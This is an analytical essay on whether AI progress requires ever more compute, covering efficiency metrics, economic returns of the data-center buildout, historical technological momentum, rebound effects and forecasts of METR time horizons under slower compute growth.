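Varoquaux and colleagues grant that scale is useful in some cases, but object to how much of the field's attention it gets. They argue against the assumptions that better performance comes from increased scale and that every interesting problem needs a large model.

There is good evidence that useful AI does not always need large amounts of computing. Researchers predicting whether surgery would stop a patient's epileptic seizures found no difference in accuracy among logistic regression (a simple statistical formula), collections of decision trees and deep learning. A well-known 2018 paper reported deep-learning predictions from hospital records, but its appendices showed logistic regression doing equally well. Decision trees often predict better than neural networks on the tables of numbers that businesses typically keep, and they run much faster.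 A robot that could serve dishes and do other household tasks used a vision network with 11 million parameters, which fits in 22 megabytes of memory.

This is partly because medical data are often scarce. A large model trained on a few hundred patients can memorize them instead of learning a pattern that holds for new patients. Doctors may also need something other than accuracy, such as a reliable estimate of how uncertain a prediction is.

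The evidence against the first assumption is weaker. Varoquaux and colleagues plot performance against model size or running time on six kinds of task, from outlining organs in medical scans to understanding text, and find that the gains tend to level off. But scores on a test with a maximum have to level off, even if the models keep improving in ways the test doesn't measure. The useful size also depends on the task. A model that takes up 0.7 gigabytes of memory can do well at finding objects in a picture, while labeling every part of a scene may take 3 gigabytes and some language tasks more than 20. This fits the view that gains from scale level off sooner on easy tasks than on harder ones.

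The paper is more persuasive about why the assumption persists. Researchers want to beat the record on a few benchmarks, and a larger model is the safest way to do it. Reviewers then expect large experiments from everyone. One reviewer of a paper on calibration wondered whether the problem it studied "would vanish as the data and model become larger" and asked for a demonstration. Most university laboratories cannot afford one, so they depend on companies for compute or choose another subject.

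Policy proposals have begun to use these arguments. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) draws on the paper to recommend that developers compare every large model with simpler baselines and disclose the compute, energy and memory it uses. The framework concludes that scaling need not always be the default but should not always be discouraged.

### Counting efficiency as progress

If a bigger input isn't an achievement in itself, then getting the same result from a smaller one should count as an achievement. *Green AI* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) made this proposal early on. It calls research that buys better results with massive computation "Red AI", and asks the field to judge work by efficiency as well as accuracy. The paper breaks down the cost of a result R roughly as follows:

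Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the computation needed to run the model on one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments researchers ran to find good settings. If they double the size of the model, double the data and try ten times as many settings, the total computation rises 40-fold. Published papers often report only the best run, so readers can't tell how large H was. Schwartz and colleagues accepted that more computation still improved performance, though at a falling rate, and left open whether the gains would ever stop.

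Varoquaux and colleagues plot the idea with computing resources on one axis and performance on the other. The state of the art is then a line, called a Pareto frontier, instead of a single record. A system is on the frontier if no other system does at least as well with less compute. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, starting from two existing systems, A and B.

| System | Compute | Score | Effect on the frontier |
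|---|---|---|---|
| A (existing) | 10 | 60 | – |
| B (existing) | 100 | 70 | – |
| C (new) | 1,000 | 78 | Extends it to a higher score |
| D (new) | 20 | 70 | Replaces B at a fifth of the compute |
| E (new) | 500 | 69 | None, because B does better with less |

Systems like C usually get the headlines. The proposal is to celebrate D as well. E is the clearest case of growth without progress. It uses 25 times as much compute as D and adds nothing, yet ranking the systems by their inputs would put it second.

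The leading companies would do well by this standard too. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which is the same kind of movement as from B to D. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel notes many reports that open models small enough for modest home computers, with the right software around them, are getting close to being as useful for coding as the best closed models of late 2025. Counting efficiency therefore changes which work gets credit, but it doesn't make recent AI look stagnant.

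The measure's most serious limitation is that it cannot score new abilities. No earlier system in the table scored 78, so there is no older compute figure to compare with C's, and C's gain in efficiency is undefined. A field that rewarded only efficiency would give C no credit. Varoquaux and colleagues avoid this by counting gains in both ability and efficiency, but someone must still decide how many fivefold reductions in compute are worth one new ability.

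A single compute axis also leaves out some of the resources a model depends on. D might have learned from B's outputs, or need long reasoning for every answer, and its training figure would reflect neither. A FLOP count also leaves out electricity. A later review with the same main title, *Green AI* (2025), traces how definitions that began with the amount of computation expanded to cover energy, carbon and a system's whole life cycle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested measuring progress in tokens per dollar per watt. This accounts for price and power, but a model that took more words to reach the same answer would produce more tokens and so could look better.

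Rewarding efficient small systems could also favor the wrong methods, since some innovations help only at large scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. A method can therefore look bad on a small model just because nobody tuned it properly. According to the paper, small experiments are still useful for comparing model designs if researchers take care, but their ability to predict results at large scale is limited.

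Greater efficiency does not guarantee lower total use of computing. AlexNet's use of graphics chips was a huge efficiency gain, as Varoquaux and colleagues point out, but far more computing followed. Efficiency is therefore a reasonable measure of technical progress but a poor one of environmental burden.

### New mathematics and the most capable models

The best recent argument for scale is that the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 came from the most capable models. The algorithms for 3-SAT, for example, came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most compute. Small models didn't find them first, and a researcher who had spent the year making a 2024 model ten times cheaper wouldn't have found them either. These results belong with C in the table.

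Cost matters less for some tasks than for others. Somebody has to find a proof only once, and then anyone can check it and build on it, so a proof can be worth finding even if it is extremely expensive. A hospital that wants a prediction for every patient pays for each one, so a model that is slightly more accurate but a thousand times more expensive may be useless to it. Much of the disagreement between Varoquaux and colleagues and the defenders of scale arises because the two sides have different tasks in mind.

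Hooker observes that small models already learn the common patterns in their training data, and that the largest gains from extra size are on rare ones. Hooker considers this a very inefficient way to learn a small fraction of the data. But the observation also helps defenders of scaling, because the rare patterns can be the valuable ones. An open problem in mathematics, for example, may well depend on a technique that appears in only a handful of papers.

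The results don't prove that compute was decisive. The most capable models aren't necessarily those trained with the most compute, as Anthropic's comparatively small training runs show, and their developers had also spent years improving reinforcement learning and reasoning. The breakthroughs justify building more capable models, but they justify growth in compute only to the extent that compute made the models more capable.

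### Has the public benefited?

New theorems are valuable in themselves, but the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year rests mostly on what AI will do for people outside mathematics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates the effect on the US economy so far. He used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centers and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

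By the third quarter of 2026, that spending was above the trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. But the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points, mainly because so much of the equipment was imported. Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending went abroad for chips and other equipment, so only $25 of every extra $100 paid for American production. The rise in AI companies' share prices also added to GDP, because people with more wealth spend more. Together, the buildout and the rise in share prices raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

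These figures measure the effect of demand, meaning the jobs and income that come from building data centers and from spending by richer shareholders. They leave out anything the data centers do once they are running. Equally expensive equipment that nobody ever switched on would have produced about the same 0.3%. Citing the GDP figure as a benefit of AI therefore counts the same spending twice, once as an input and once as a benefit.

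The spending also competes with other uses of money. In an economy near full employment, extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher, which discourages other investment, such as housebuilding. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, though Furman doesn't show that AI caused the fall. The estimates come from a single model, and Furman cautions in *What If?* that it tends to produce small responses, partly because its designers estimated it using data from calm periods.

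Higher productivity would be a better sign of benefit, because it would mean that people get more done with AI than without it. In the November analysis, Furman calls the signs of this "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports a July interview in which Furman guessed that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019.

Output per hour of work grew by roughly 2.5% over the year to early 2026, but it can rise simply because workers have more equipment or because businesses work their existing staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates that removing both effects leaves growth of 0.07% for that year, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve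 find only small effects of AI on productivity, and think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI.

Companies' own reports are mixed. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents McKinsey's annual survey, which covered 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

| Question | Share of respondents |
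|---|---|
| Regular AI use in at least one part of the organization | Nearly 90% |
| AI has improved the respondent's own productivity | 80% |
| AI has contributed to operating profit | 37%, about the same as in 2025 |
| "High performers", with a significant effect and at least 5% of operating profit | About 6%, also unchanged |

Over the same year, the best models improved rapidly and the share of organizations expanding AI across their whole business rose from 38% to 44%, but this didn't lead more companies to report a profit from AI. Optimism may explain some of the gap between 80% and 37%. Saving an employee two hours on a report also doesn't raise profits unless somebody uses those hours well.

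However, the flat 37% is weaker evidence of stagnation than it appears. The question counts a company once whether AI added a thousand dollars to its profit or a billion, so the total effect could have doubled without changing the share. Profits also exclude benefits that go to customers. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to lower prices, so that none earns more. Company profits also don't include the value people get from free or cheap help with homework or a medical question.

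Benefits may also take time. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Later studies found large gains from the internet, many for households. Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have seen no results yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most haven't used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned how and gained a lot. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because results dip before they rise.

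Past technologies make a lag before the benefits appear plausible, but a technology that was never going to produce them would look much the same in its early years. Tracking whether Furman's successful 10% grows would be a good way to tell the two apart. McKinsey's unchanged 6% is a mildly discouraging sign, although the two groups are defined differently.

If the benefits do arrive, something other than more compute may bring them. Furman says companies use only a small part of what existing models can do, and that productivity could rise even if the models never improved again. On this account, the main obstacle for most companies is learning how to reorganize their work around AI. More chips could still help by making AI cheaper, since about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of it. But making today's models cheaper to use is a different goal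 from training ever larger ones.

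## Why does the industry keep scaling?

Each equal gain in a model's performance takes a bigger increase in compute than the last, and most companies that use AI don't yet credit it with any of their profit. AI developers and their suppliers still keep spending more. One explanation is that customers pay enough to justify the spending. Another is that contracts, factories, skills and rivalries now keep the industry scaling whether or not the next step is worth its cost. The historian Thomas Hughes found a similar pattern in the electricity industry and called it technological momentum.

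### Hughes and the power companies

Hughes set out the idea of technological momentum in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification from 1880 to 1930. According to the summary in *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a widely used technology becomes hard to displace because engineers have learned the skills it requires, factories make its special parts, and investors have tied up money in it. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, quote Hughes's later definition of momentum as a "mass of technological, organizational and attitudinal components" that tends to keep growing in the same direction.

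Hughes's 1994 essay on momentum, reprinted in Johnson's *Technology and Society*, uses the Electric Bond and Share Company (EBASCO) as its main example. General Electric founded EBASCO in 1905, and EBASCO controlled electric utilities by owning their stock. It advised the utilities on what to build, did the engineering and sold the stocks and bonds that paid for the work. General Electric learned from EBASCO what equipment the utilities needed, and supplied it. By the 1920s EBASCO rivaled a large railroad in capital, customers and influence on governments. Engineering schools trained people for the industry, and whole communities had an interest in its growth. Hughes thought that only a very large event, such as the Great Depression, could break momentum like this.

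Physical plant can have the same effect. During the First World War, the German chemical company BASF built expensive high-pressure plants to make nitrogen compounds for fertilizer and explosives. When the war ended, it had far more capacity than the market needed and many engineers with too little to do, so its managers looked for other uses for the plants and skills. They started with methanol and moved on to making gasoline from coal, which became BASF's largest research investment of the Weimar years. The Nazi government later bought the gasoline in large amounts.

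Hughes didn't think that technology develops by itself. His *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991) compares Chicago, where a few large power stations supplied a single system, with London, which had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. British engineers were as good as American ones, but Parliament had protected local governments, which couldn't regulate a system that extended beyond their boundaries. Londoners paid more for their electricity as a result, but the case shows that politics can keep a technology small, which Hughes believed is easiest while a system is young.

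Hirsh and Sovacool describe how American utilities gained momentum and then lost it. Samuel Insull's Chicago company installed a 5-megawatt steam turbine in 1905, and by 1972 the largest American units produced 1,300 megawatts. Bigger turbines made power cheaper. In 2004 dollars, residential customers paid about 544 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970. But in the 1960s and 1970s the largest units began to develop distorted turbine blades and furnace problems, and managers went back to smaller, more reliable ones. The energy crisis of 1973 then raised costs, and a 1978 law helped small independent plants compete.

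For about sixty years, both momentum and good returns pushed the utilities toward larger turbines. An observer in 1950 couldn't have told which was responsible, because larger turbines were a good investment anyway. It is similarly difficult to tell which one drives scaling in AI.

### Three trillion dollars of promises

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The money is for data centers, leases and energy, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). IT之家 divides the same total into $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's was over $800 billion, nearly half of it for data center leases that hadn't started yet, with payments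 spread over as long as 30 years.

These commitments have grown very quickly. About three months earlier, Alphabet had reported $902 billion and Meta nearly $700 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*. The October total is an imprecise measure of AI investment because it includes some of Meta's consumer hardware and payments for licensed content, and leaves out existing leases and debt.

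*Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts expected capital spending in 2026 alone at $745 billion. Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* lists planned spending of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta.

Once a company has signed a lease on a data center, running it can make sense even at a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center costs $10 billion a year to lease and $2 billion a year to run, and brings in $5 billion a year. A company that knew this in advance wouldn't sign, because it would lose $7 billion a year. After signing, it still loses $7 billion a year if it runs the data center, but it loses $10 billion a year if it leaves the building empty. So it runs the data center and looks for more uses for it,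 as BASF did with its nitrogen plants.

Sunk investment can keep compute at a high level, because companies keep using the data centers they already have. Other forces have to account for the growth in compute, since a company that expects to lose $7 billion a year on a second data center has no reason to lease one.

One reason the industry keeps scaling may be the number of people who now depend on the buildout. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more than their operations bring in. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again by 2028. Until then, it plans to have suppliers finance some of its equipment and customers pay in advance. This spreads the cost and gives those suppliers and customers a stake in finishing the projects.

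### Chips made for one kind of method

Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than other ideas. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by the 1980s, but the available hardware was poorly suited to them until graphics chips came into use.

Each success then makes a method's next success easier. Chipmakers add more circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers, because neural networks rely on that operation. Programmers write software for those chips, and students learn to use it. A method that relies on other operations runs slowly, so a researcher who tries it may blame the idea rather than the chip. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a design from Geoffrey Hinton's group meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. Some of its operations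 ran poorly on existing hardware.

Competition between chipmakers has done little to change this. The main alternative to Nvidia's graphics chips is Google's TPU, which does the same kind of multiplication. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

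The hardware lottery is a good explanation of why the industry sticks with neural networks, but a weaker one of why it keeps building bigger clusters. A Transformer that needs half the compute runs on the same chips as the old one, so nobody has to throw anything away. Hughes called such improvements conservative inventions because they preserve the system they belong to. Radical inventions threaten that system and often have to come from outside it. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes recalls an inventor whose large employer paid for an independent workshop to get the inventor away from the company's bureaucracy.

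### Expectations that help to come true

Moore's law is the best-known case of a forecast that coordinated an industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software, all from different companies, and none of them is much use before the others are ready. If everyone expects the next generation in two years, each company can prepare for that date, and the chips are more likely to arrive on time. The industry published formal roadmaps for this purpose from the 1990s until 2016.

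Forecasts of AI growth now give suppliers a reason to expand, because companies that make products such as memory chips or gas turbines have to decide years ahead how much to produce. OpenAI expects its data center capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. MacKenzie also cites estimates from two banks. Morgan Stanley's researchers estimate $2.9 trillion in worldwide spending on data centers from 2025 to 2028. Citigroup estimates $7.8 trillion in total AI investment from 2025 to 2030, which is more than the United States is likely to spend on defense over those years.

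Companies also advertise the size of their data centers. In July 2025, an image spread online of Hyperion, a data center Meta is building in Louisiana, laid over a map of Manhattan and covering much of the island. MacKenzie assumed that a critic had made it, but Mark Zuckerberg had posted it. Suppliers and investors can take the same image that critics see as an accusation of excess as a sign that Meta means to keep buying.

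AI scaling differs from Moore's law in what companies gain by meeting the forecast. A chip company that kept to the schedule had a cheaper transistor to sell and plenty of buyers for it. Shared expectations can get an AI data center built on time, but its customers may not pay enough to cover the cost.

### Rivalry

MacKenzie suggests two motives for spending more as the returns diminish. Many people in the industry believe that AI is a "winner takes all" business, in which even a slightly better model could bring disproportionate rewards or a near monopoly. They also seem to hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to a dramatic change, such as artificial general intelligence.

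A game shows how the first motive can push spending up. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $300 billion. Each can spend either $10 billion or $100 billion on compute. The bigger spender gets the whole market, and if both companies spend the same, they split it equally. The table gives one company's profit in billions of dollars.

| | Rival spends $10 billion | Rival spends $100 billion |
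|---|---|---|
| Company spends $10 billion | 140 | −10 |
| Company spends $100 billion | 200 | 50 |

Each company makes more by spending $100 billion, whatever its rival does, so both spend that much and make $50 billion each. They could have made $140 billion each if both had spent less. Diminishing returns don't stop this kind of race as long as the better model wins, however small its lead.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that one company will win the whole market. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) shows that Anthropic's revenue was far below OpenAI's at the start of 2024 and had nearly caught up by August 2026. OpenAI's head start evidently didn't secure the market. But spending decisions depend on what executives believe, and they may still expect a single winner later.

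Anthropic's behavior suggests how hard it is to hold back. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or gambling recklessly, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In February 2026 he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of the others. In April OpenAI told investors that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic. About a week later, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over the next decade for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

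By November, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic had spent $433 million in 2023 and was now spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Kim's explanation is that Anthropic underestimated how much compute its customers would want, which is simpler than the idea that rivalry forced the company to drop its caution.

### Cloud companies on both sides of the deal

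OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. These companies earn more when AI developers use more compute, and some also own part of the developers. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic along with the April agreement, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more. If Anthropic grows, Amazon receives more rent and its stake becomes more valuable.

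General Electric had a similar arrangement. Before it set up EBASCO, it used another company to hold utilities' securities and fund utilities that bought its equipment. In both cases, the supplier provides some of the money that customers spend on its product, which can make each project look sounder than it is.

The circle explains only part of the Amazon deal. Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, Anthropic still has to find at least $75 billion elsewhere. Other investors may provide some of that, but over a decade most would have to come from people who pay to use Claude.

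Cloud companies also take on much of the risk. If an AI developer can't pay its rent, the cloud company is left with the building and the chips, and may still owe rent on a lease of its own. Investors in electric utility holding companies took a similar risk, and many of them lost huge sums in the Depression.

### DeepSeek and the rebound effect

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its earlier V3. DeepSeek had trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, yet V3 was at least as good as the largest version of Meta's Llama 3. Many investors concluded that AI companies would soon need fewer chips, and on January 27 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value. MacKenzie describes this as a moment when an AI bubble might have burst.

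Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested roughly $250 billion in 2024. Their investment rose to about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, which projects $725 billion for 2026.

Nadella, of Microsoft, responded to DeepSeek by citing the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. This is a rebound effect: people use a resource more efficiently, and total use of it goes up. (Economists also use the term for a weaker response that cancels only part of the saving.)

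Whether a more efficient method raises total compute use depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 2%. Suppose a company sells a million AI-written reports a month at $1 each and spends all the revenue on compute. A new method halves the compute per report, and the price falls to 50 cents. If customers then buy 1.4 million reports, the company's compute bill falls from $1 million to $700,000. If they buy four million, it rises to $2 million.

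More generally, suppose a method becomes g times as efficient, the price falls in proportion, and the elasticity is a constant ε. Then

use of AI grows by a factor of g^ε, and total compute by g^ε / g = g^(ε−1)

The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles.

| Price elasticity | AI use is multiplied by | Total compute is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
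| 2 | 4 | 2 |

Total compute rises only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. Demand for electricity seems to have been this elastic for a long time. Hirsh and Sovacool's growth rates imply that Americans used about 350 times as much electricity in 1973 as in 1900. Its price for households fell about 54-fold over roughly the same period, so people spent more on electricity even as it got cheaper. But population, incomes and the number of electrical appliances also grew, so falling prices explain only some of the increase.

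Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that compute costs are falling fast but usage is growing faster, so total spending keeps rising. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the hardware grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much work, yet companies still bought far more hardware.

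These numbers don't give a valid price elasticity. An elasticity compares sales of the same product at two prices, but the AI agents of 2026 can do things that earlier ones couldn't do at any price. Some of the extra demand came from better models and would have appeared even if prices had stayed the same.

### Does better AI make companies buy more chips?

Shortly after the DeepSeek shock, Epoch AI argued that algorithmic progress would probably raise spending on compute. It didn't base this argument on the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use of a resource. Most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency reduces total energy use, though the effect varies between markets. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, while more fuel-efficient cars mostly just save their owners money.

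Epoch AI's argument relies on two other effects. First, a better method lets a large training run produce a stronger model, which can make the run a better investment. Second, cheaper AI can replace other things companies pay for, above all human labor. If buyers switch to AI readily enough as it gets cheaper, they spend a growing share of their budgets on it.

A more efficient training method doesn't automatically make larger runs more attractive. If a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of effective compute, as Sam Altman proposes, a method that is three times as efficient adds the same amount of intelligence to a small run as to a large one, and doubling the budget adds as much as it did before. The better method then makes a larger run more attractive only if each added unit of intelligence is worth more than the last, or if the method works better at larger scale. Epoch AI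 expects DeepSeek's main innovations to keep improving performance at unprecedented scales. It contrasts them with distillation, which mostly helps more developers catch up to a level others have already reached.

Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving quickly. Efficiency gains therefore don't always reduce investment, but they may not have caused the increase either. Spending might have risen even faster if methods hadn't improved and companies had needed more chips to get the same results.

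The history of ordinary computers supports both sides. The price of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, but the share declined after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Most people who wanted a computer or a phone already had one, and a second phone adds little if its owner can only use one at a time.

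Epoch AI accepts that AI could follow the same path if it stays roughly as useful as a good chatbot, but thinks AI is different because it may come to replace workers. In early 2025, spending on all computing hardware made up about 0.6% of American economic output, while wages and other pay made up about 60%. If companies moved all the money they spend on pay to AI, spending on compute could rise a hundredfold even if the economy didn't grow. So the rebound effect may be strong for years and then weaken, depending on how much work AI can take over.

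### The case that customers are paying for it

The simplest explanation for the boom is that people want to buy AI. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. In 2026 it was growing about 7.5-fold a year, much faster than either company's spending on compute.

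Revenue also roughly matches that spending. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter spending was almost $40 billion at an annual rate. Together that is about $90 billion, a little less than the $105 billion of revenue, though the figures cover slightly different periods and leave out salaries and other costs. Supply seems to be the tighter limit, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

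Investors don't seem to reward spending for its own sake. Axios reported in April that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because Anthropic had shown more discipline. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) cites Anthropic's buildout as evidence that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The availability of funding is easier to explain if investors expect to get their money back, though many investors can be wrong at once, as they were in the dot-com boom.

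This case is strong for the chips that customers are using now, and weaker for capacity that companies have ordered for the 2030s. Part of the $745 billion for 2026 pays for data centers that will open later, and Meta's longest leases run for 30 years. Two or three years of very fast revenue growth can't show whether these commitments will pay off. Customers who pay for answers from today's model cover the cost of running it, but those sales don't show whether training a model with ten times the compute would bring in enough extra revenue to justify the expense.

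### Telling momentum from good returns

While AI sells well, both explanations predict that companies will keep scaling. They make different predictions for less favorable conditions.

| Situation | If companies follow returns | If momentum carries them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stand idle and rental prices fall | They soon cut new orders | They keep ordering |
| A larger model earns less than it cost | They don't make the next one larger | They make it larger anyway |
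| A cheaper method needs different hardware | They switch to it | They keep refining the old method |
| A new company has no old contracts or plants | It spends as heavily as established ones | It spends less, or differently |

The first situation hasn't arisen, since chip rental prices rose in 2026, but something like the second has. After GPT-4.5 scored lower than OpenAI's reasoning models, the company put more of its effort into reinforcement learning and reasoning. Developers had also made their models smaller after GPT-4. They were willing to give up one kind of scaling when it was no longer worthwhile, but they used the compute in other ways, and total compute kept growing. This is evidence against momentum in model size, but it is little evidence either way about momentum in chips.

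Newcomers also provide some evidence that rivalry and shared expectations help drive scaling, since these affect new companies as much as old ones. xAI had no old data centers to protect when it built Colossus, so sunk investment can't explain its decision.

The most useful evidence would be the forecasts that companies make before they approve a large training run or a lease. If they regularly approve projects that their own analysts expect to lose money, or ignore earlier forecasts that turned out too high, that would suggest they are scaling out of momentum. If they cancel the projects with the worst prospects, they are probably scaling because they expect good returns. Published figures for revenue and total capital spending can't settle the question, because they mix good projects with bad ones.

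Good returns explain the current use of compute better than momentum does. Momentum is a more plausible explanation for the long-term commitments, and it may matter most after demand slows. Hughes would probably have seen AI as a young system still gathering momentum, since companies have signed most of these contracts in the past two years.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. No incident had forced the decision. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

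This shows that competition does not make pausing impossible, since a leading company can voluntarily postpone its most important training run even while rivals are racing it and demand exceeds what it can supply.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, so its researchers can still find better methods, which may benefit the model they start training in January.

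The delay is also a weak test of momentum in Hughes's sense, which concerns the growth and direction of a whole system. Anthropic can postpone one run and use the same chips for experiments or customers, without giving up a data center or disappointing a supplier. In the month of the delay, its spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. A stronger test would be for a company to cancel a large lease, or to train its next model with no more compute than the last, while its rivals kept scaling.

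## What would slower growth in compute do to AI progress?

Many AI forecasts plot past ability against dates and extend the line. But time alone doesn't improve models. Compute grew about fourfold a year over the period such charts cover, so a line that fits ability against the date fits it about as well against the logarithm of compute. Extending the line to 2030 therefore assumes that compute will keep growing at its old rate, or that something else will make up the shortfall. The chart can't be used to test this assumption, because compute kept growing throughout the period.

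Forecasters most often extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of software tasks, gives models the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve falls to 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because models fail less often on short tasks. The human time is a measure of difficulty, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a one-hour task.

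Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that rate continued, a model would reach a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) after 7.6 more doublings, in the second half of 2029.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

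Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to such dates if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F is a smooth function that turns effective compute into a horizon. The second equation describes how methods improve:

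dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments. λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Research labor doesn't appear because Whitfill and colleagues assume compute is the bottleneck.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency settles into steady growth too, at λ/β times that rate. If efficiency grew any faster, ideas would get harder to find more quickly than the extra experiments could make up for, and progress would slow down again. Assuming that training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, the two equations combine into

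growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Growth rates here are on a logarithmic scale, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Both horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

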